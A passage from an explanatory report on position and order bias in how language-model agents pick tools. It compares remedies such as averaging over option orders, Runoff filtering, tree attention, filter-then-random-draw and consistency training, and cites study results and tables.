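A host can keep a separate cached prompt for each order, which makes averaging cheaper than reshuffling before every request. In the earlier example of a 20-request task on Claude Opus 5.5, the input cost $0.66 with one new order per session. With five orders, the input would cost about $3.30, and the host would also pay for five sets of replies.

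### When the answers disagree

An agent that always picks the first tool votes for A when the order is AB and for B when it is BA. Across all K rotations of a list of K tools, each tool gets exactly one vote. Averaging therefore produces a tie, because the agent's answers contain no information about the tools. If the host breaks the tie at random, it has made K calls to choose a tool at random. If it breaks ties in favour of the tool listed first, the original bias returns.

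A tied vote over the two orders doesn't show that the tools are equally good. Wang gave GPT-5.4-nano one tool with a suitable numeric limit and another that was praised but had too low a limit, and the model favoured the second slot by 71 percentage points. A vote over both orders would therefore tie for at least 71% of those pairs, and breaking the ties at random would pick the unsuitable tool half the time.

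Agreement across orders doesn't prove that a choice is good either. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, gave models 1,700 exam questions in eight orders: the original, its reverse and six random ones. They focused on Jev, one of the decision models Munot tested. Voting over the eight orders improved Jev's accuracy only modestly, and even its unanimous answers were often wrong.

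Jev's answers also changed much more than its average accuracy did. Reversing the options turned 113 of Jev 1.14's correct answers into wrong ones and 120 wrong answers into correct ones, for a net gain of seven. Another 176 answers changed from one wrong option to another. Across all eight orders, its accuracy varied by less than two points, but the number of questions it had got wrong at least once rose from 840 to 1,079. Song and colleagues also sent the original order eight times, and Jev lost far fewer of its correct answers in those runs, so random variation explains only part of the change.

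### Why rotations leave some of the effect

Decision models (also called System One models), such as Jev, read the request and the options once and return probabilities instead of writing an answer. This makes them fast and cheap to run, and an agent can use one to choose its next tool. Most recent tests of averaging use decision models because their probabilities are easy to combine.

*Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) tested averaging over rotations of the option order. (Jianguo Huang led this study, not the earlier one on shuffled ToolBench lists.) The researchers had the open model Qwen3-8B sort banking requests by purpose, and read its answers from the probabilities it gave the option letters. With two options, shuffling changed 4.7% of its answers, and averaging reduced that to 0.3%. With 20 options, averaging reduced it from 17.0% to 10.3%.

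Two tools have only two orders, so the rotations cover them all. With three, no rotation of ABC is also a rotation of ACB, so a host that receives one list may get a different answer from a host that receives the other. The orders of five tools form 24 separate groups of rotations, so the original order still influences the result.

A host can remove that influence by sorting the tools in a standard way before rotating them, so that it always uses the same group of orders, whatever order the tools arrived in. But consistent results aren't necessarily fair. If a tool gains from following a vaguely described rival, sorting by name could make that advantage permanent.

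Huang and colleagues proposed a method called Runoff that avoids comparing the full list. The model first judges each option by itself with a yes-or-no question. Runoff keeps the top three options, and more if those three hold less than 99% of the probability. It ranks them by score, then averages over the rotations of that ranking. None of these steps uses the original order, so the answer can't depend on it.

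With 20 options and a shortlist of three, Runoff has the model read 20 + 3² = 29 options instead of 400. On ten-option exam questions, shuffling the options changed 44.4% of Qwen3-8B's single-call answers, 24.7% of its answers averaged over rotations and none of its Runoff answers. Runoff was 51.6% accurate, compared with 53.1% for rotations and 47.6% for a single call. It does worse than rotations on reasoning questions like these because its first stage more often drops the correct answer.

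Runoff also works on closed models, but Jev still changed 0.9% of its answers on average. This is because it sometimes responds differently to identical requests, which no choice of orders can prevent.

### Eight methods compared on one model

Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison so far in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*. They built a baseline decision model from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and trained it on 891,107 examples with the correct options spread evenly over the positions. They then applied eight methods to the same design.

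They tested each question in K orders that put every option in every position once. Average accuracy is the mean over those orders. The accuracy drop is the gap between that average and the share of questions that the model got right in every order. These are the averages over seven test sets:

| Method | How it works | Average accuracy | Accuracy drop (points) | Passes per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
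| Baseline | Reads the options once, in the given order | 67.9% | 10.4 | 1 |
| Prior correction | Divides out the model's average preference for each slot | 67.9% | 12.5 | 1, plus extra on 5% of questions |
| Temperature per slot | Rescales the scores for each slot | 68.0% | 10.4 | 1 |
| Shuffled training | Goes through the training data twice, in new orders | 68.6% | 9.8 | 1 |
| Random orders | Averages over eight random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 | 8 |
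| Rotations | Averages over all K rotations | Not run on every set | Not run on every set | K |
| Filter, then rotate | Uses Runoff | 68.5% | 0 | About 5 to 98 |
| Separate encoding | Reads each option without the question | 60.5% | 0 | K + 1 |
| Tree attention | Reads the options as parallel branches | 67.9% | 0 | 1 |

Prior correction and temperature scaling failed because each applies the same correction to every question. Liu and colleagues suggest that the baseline had no strong general preference for certain slots, and that order affected different questions in different ways. The same problem arises with tools. In Wang's results, GPT-5.4-nano leaned 72 points towards the first of two identical tools in one case and 71 points towards the second in another, so correcting for the first lean would make the second worse.

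Averaging over more random orders reduced the drop, with diminishing returns. It fell from 10.4 points to 7.0 with two orders, 5.0 with four and 3.5 with eight. Rotations were less efficient, perhaps because they keep most neighbouring options together. On exam questions with ten options, averaging over ten rotations left a drop of 8.7 points, while eight random orders left 7.8.

Separate encoding removed the effect of order but lowered accuracy by 7.4 points. On questions with a negation, such as which item does *not* belong in a group, accuracy fell from the baseline's 68% to 44%, because the model had processed each option without seeing the word "not".

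Like the method for image-and-text models described earlier, tree attention stops the options from drawing on one another and gives them the same starting position number. Each option can still draw on the question, and the final scoring step can draw on all the options. With the three weather tools, the model would process `metro_weather` the same way whether `skycast_weather` came before or after it. Rounding errors changed the result in at most 0.06% of comparisons between orders.

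A model trained with tree attention matched the baseline's accuracy. Adding tree attention to the baseline without retraining lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. With 151 options, tree attention took a median of 44 milliseconds per question, compared with 41 for the baseline, 268 for eight random orders, 2,768 for filtering and rotating, and 4,785 for all the rotations.

None of the seven test sets involved choosing a tool, though the training data included 15,000 examples of choosing a tool to call. Three test sets contained multiple-choice exam questions, three involved identifying the intent behind a request, and one, Mind2Web, involved choosing which element of a web page to use next. Agents' prompts usually list the tools before the user's question, whereas tree attention in this study relied on options that came after the question. A host with an open model would have to move the tools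 after the question or test whether the method still works with the tools first.

### Agents that take many steps

A host can ask a model five times which tool it would call, but it can't always run all five calls. If the tools send email, for example, running all five would send the customer five messages. The host therefore has to tally the model's answers before it runs any tool.

Voting only at the end of the task doesn't work either. If five copies of an agent each see the tools in a different order, one might create a shopping basket at the first shop and another at the second. From then on, their conversations contain different results, so they are no longer making the same decision and their choices can't be averaged.

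The host instead has to take a vote at every step, run the winning call once and add its result to all five conversations. A 20-step task then takes 100 requests to the model instead of 20. The copies may also agree on a tool but give it different arguments, which a vote on tool names doesn't settle. A close vote may also move the task from one provider to another halfway through, unless the host fixes the provider after the first choice.

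Small effects at each step add up over a task. If order could change the choice at 5% of steps, independently of each other, only 36% of 20-step tasks would be unaffected.

Liu and colleagues found this kind of build-up on Mind2Web, where each step offered ten elements of a web page. OpenAI's Decisions API got every step right on 8.9% of tasks on average, but did so in every order tested on only 3.0%. The corresponding figures for the strongest open model, Mammoth 27B, were 14.2% and 10.3%. In tasks with at least five steps, Mammoth's worst-case success was 88.8% of its average at the first step and 53.8% by the fifth.

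At each step of those tests, the researchers showed the model the correct earlier actions, even if it had chosen wrongly before. The tests therefore didn't measure how an error in real use can send the agent to the wrong page and make its later choices harder.

### Filtering the tools, then drawing one at random

Blankenstein and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs only one extra model call. A smaller model, Qwen3-14B, reads the request and the list and returns the tools that can do the job. The host picks one at random and gives the main model only that tool. Since the main model has no list to choose from, its position bias and its preferences between providers can't affect the choice.

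They tested the remedy on GPT-4.1 mini with their groups of interchangeable tools:

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Positional bias | 0.422 | 0.079 |
| API bias | 0.338 | 0.108 |
| Combined | 0.380 | 0.094 |

Even random choices would score about 0.04 on each of the first two measures, so the remedy removed most of both biases but probably not all.

The filter is one likely source of the remaining effect. Blankenstein and colleagues tested it separately on 1,000 requests, each with eight candidate tools, two to five of them suitable. Its precision was 0.996, so almost every tool it kept could do the job. Its recall was 0.886, so it dropped about 11% of the suitable tools. It returned exactly the right set for 69% of requests.

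The filter's mistakes matter most when few tools are suitable. For the 300 requests with two suitable tools, its precision was perfect but its recall was only 0.772, which implies that it kept both tools for 163 requests and only one for the other 137. In those 137 cases, the filter in effect picked the provider, because only one tool was left for the random draw. If it always dropped the same provider's tool, the other provider would get about 73% of the requests.

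Qwen3-14B also receives the candidates as an ordered list, so the filter could have its own position bias. Judging each tool separately, as Runoff does, would rule that out but would require one short judgement per tool.

A larger drawback is that a random draw treats every suitable tool as equally good. A filter that asks only whether a tool can do the job might keep all three of Chu and colleagues' question-answering services, despite their accuracies of 64.3%, 52.0% and 12.3%. Different ways of dividing the requests would give these results:

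| Rule | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Always use the best service | 64% |
| Draw between the best two | 58% |
| Send 80% to the best and 10% to each of the others | 58% |
| Draw equally from all three | 43% |

A host could get these accuracies from its own records and set a minimum standard before the draw. Drawing between the best two services would lose about six points, compared with 21 for the equal draw. The weighted draw does as well as the draw between two, and it still sends a few requests to the weaker services, which would show whether they have improved.

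The draw also weakens the incentive that Wang described, because praise in a description can't raise a tool's chances once the tool has passed the filter. But a provider could list the same tool three times and win 75% of the draws against a rival with a single listing. To prevent this, the host could draw a provider first and then one of that provider's tools.

### Training on shuffled lists

Shuffling the contents of training examples is an old precaution. In 2024, *xLAM* shuffled the tool list, the fields within each tool and the sections of the prompt. The rewritten data raised scores by 2.3% to 18.3% on three benchmarks compared with the raw data. But the rewriting also put the data into a common format, reworded instructions and varied the output format, so the gain from shuffling alone is unknown, and the paper didn't measure position bias.

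Liu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of shuffling. Four rounds of training with a new order each time gave an accuracy drop of 9.5 points, compared with 14.2 for four rounds in one fixed order. Shuffling therefore reduced the drop by almost five points for the same amount of training. But the baseline, trained for a single round, had a drop of only 10.4 points. The extra rounds seem to have made the model overfit, which cancelled most of the benefit of shuffling. Four shuffled rounds also lowered average accuracy by 2.4 points on the three test sets that had no counterpart in the training data.

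A newer approach penalises a model for changing its choice when only the presentation changes. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, trained tool-using models on pairs of lists. In both lists, neutral labels such as `function_01` replace the tool names, so the model has to read the descriptions. The second list has a new order, new labels and a worse copy of each tool, such as one marked as deprecated.

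The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

```
D(p, q) = sum over tools of p(tool) × log(p(tool) / q(tool))
```

Here p is the model's probabilities with the changed list, and q is its probabilities with the original list. The penalty is zero if the two are the same. If the model chooses A 88.1% of the time with the changed list and 50% with the original, the divergence is 0.33. Training also rewards correct calls, since a model could otherwise avoid the penalty by being consistently wrong.

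The researchers tested the models on 2,501 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. In one set of tests, the list included two versions of the right tool, one cheaper or faster than the other, and the user asked for the better one. A model had to pick it and fill in the arguments correctly. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with neutral labels in every test:

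| Lists used in training | Consistency penalty | Better tool first | Worse tool first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 59.7% | 32.4% | 46.0% |
| Reordered | No | 37.0% | 58.1% | 47.5% |
| Reordered | Yes | 36.3% | 59.9% | 48.1% |
| Reordered, with worse copies | No | 56.7% | 46.7% | 51.7% |
| Reordered, with worse copies | Yes | 60.5% | 46.9% | 53.7% |

Training on reordered lists raised the average by 1.5 points, and the penalty added another 0.6. The first gain can't be attributed to reordering alone, because the model in the top row had also trained with the tools' real names. Tajdini and colleagues trained each version only once, so differences this small may not be repeatable.

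Training on reordered lists reversed the position effect and left it nearly as large. Without reordering, the model did 27 points better when the right tool came before its rival; after training on reordered lists, it did 21 points better when the right tool came second.

Adding the worse copies reduced the gap to 10 points, and the penalty then widened it slightly to 14. The copies may have helped by forcing the model to compare nearly identical descriptions. A model trained with one near-duplicate tool and no reordering relied much more on position, scoring 72.0% when the right tool came first and 16.1% when it came second.

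Better results on single calls didn't carry over to longer tasks. On a benchmark of customer-service conversations, the newer Qwen3.5-4B scored 68.0 on airline tasks and 57.3 on retail tasks after the full consistency training, compared with 76.0 and 66.7 after ordinary training with the tools' real names. The confidence intervals are wide, especially for the airline tasks, but the scores are no evidence that consistency training helped the agent complete the tasks.
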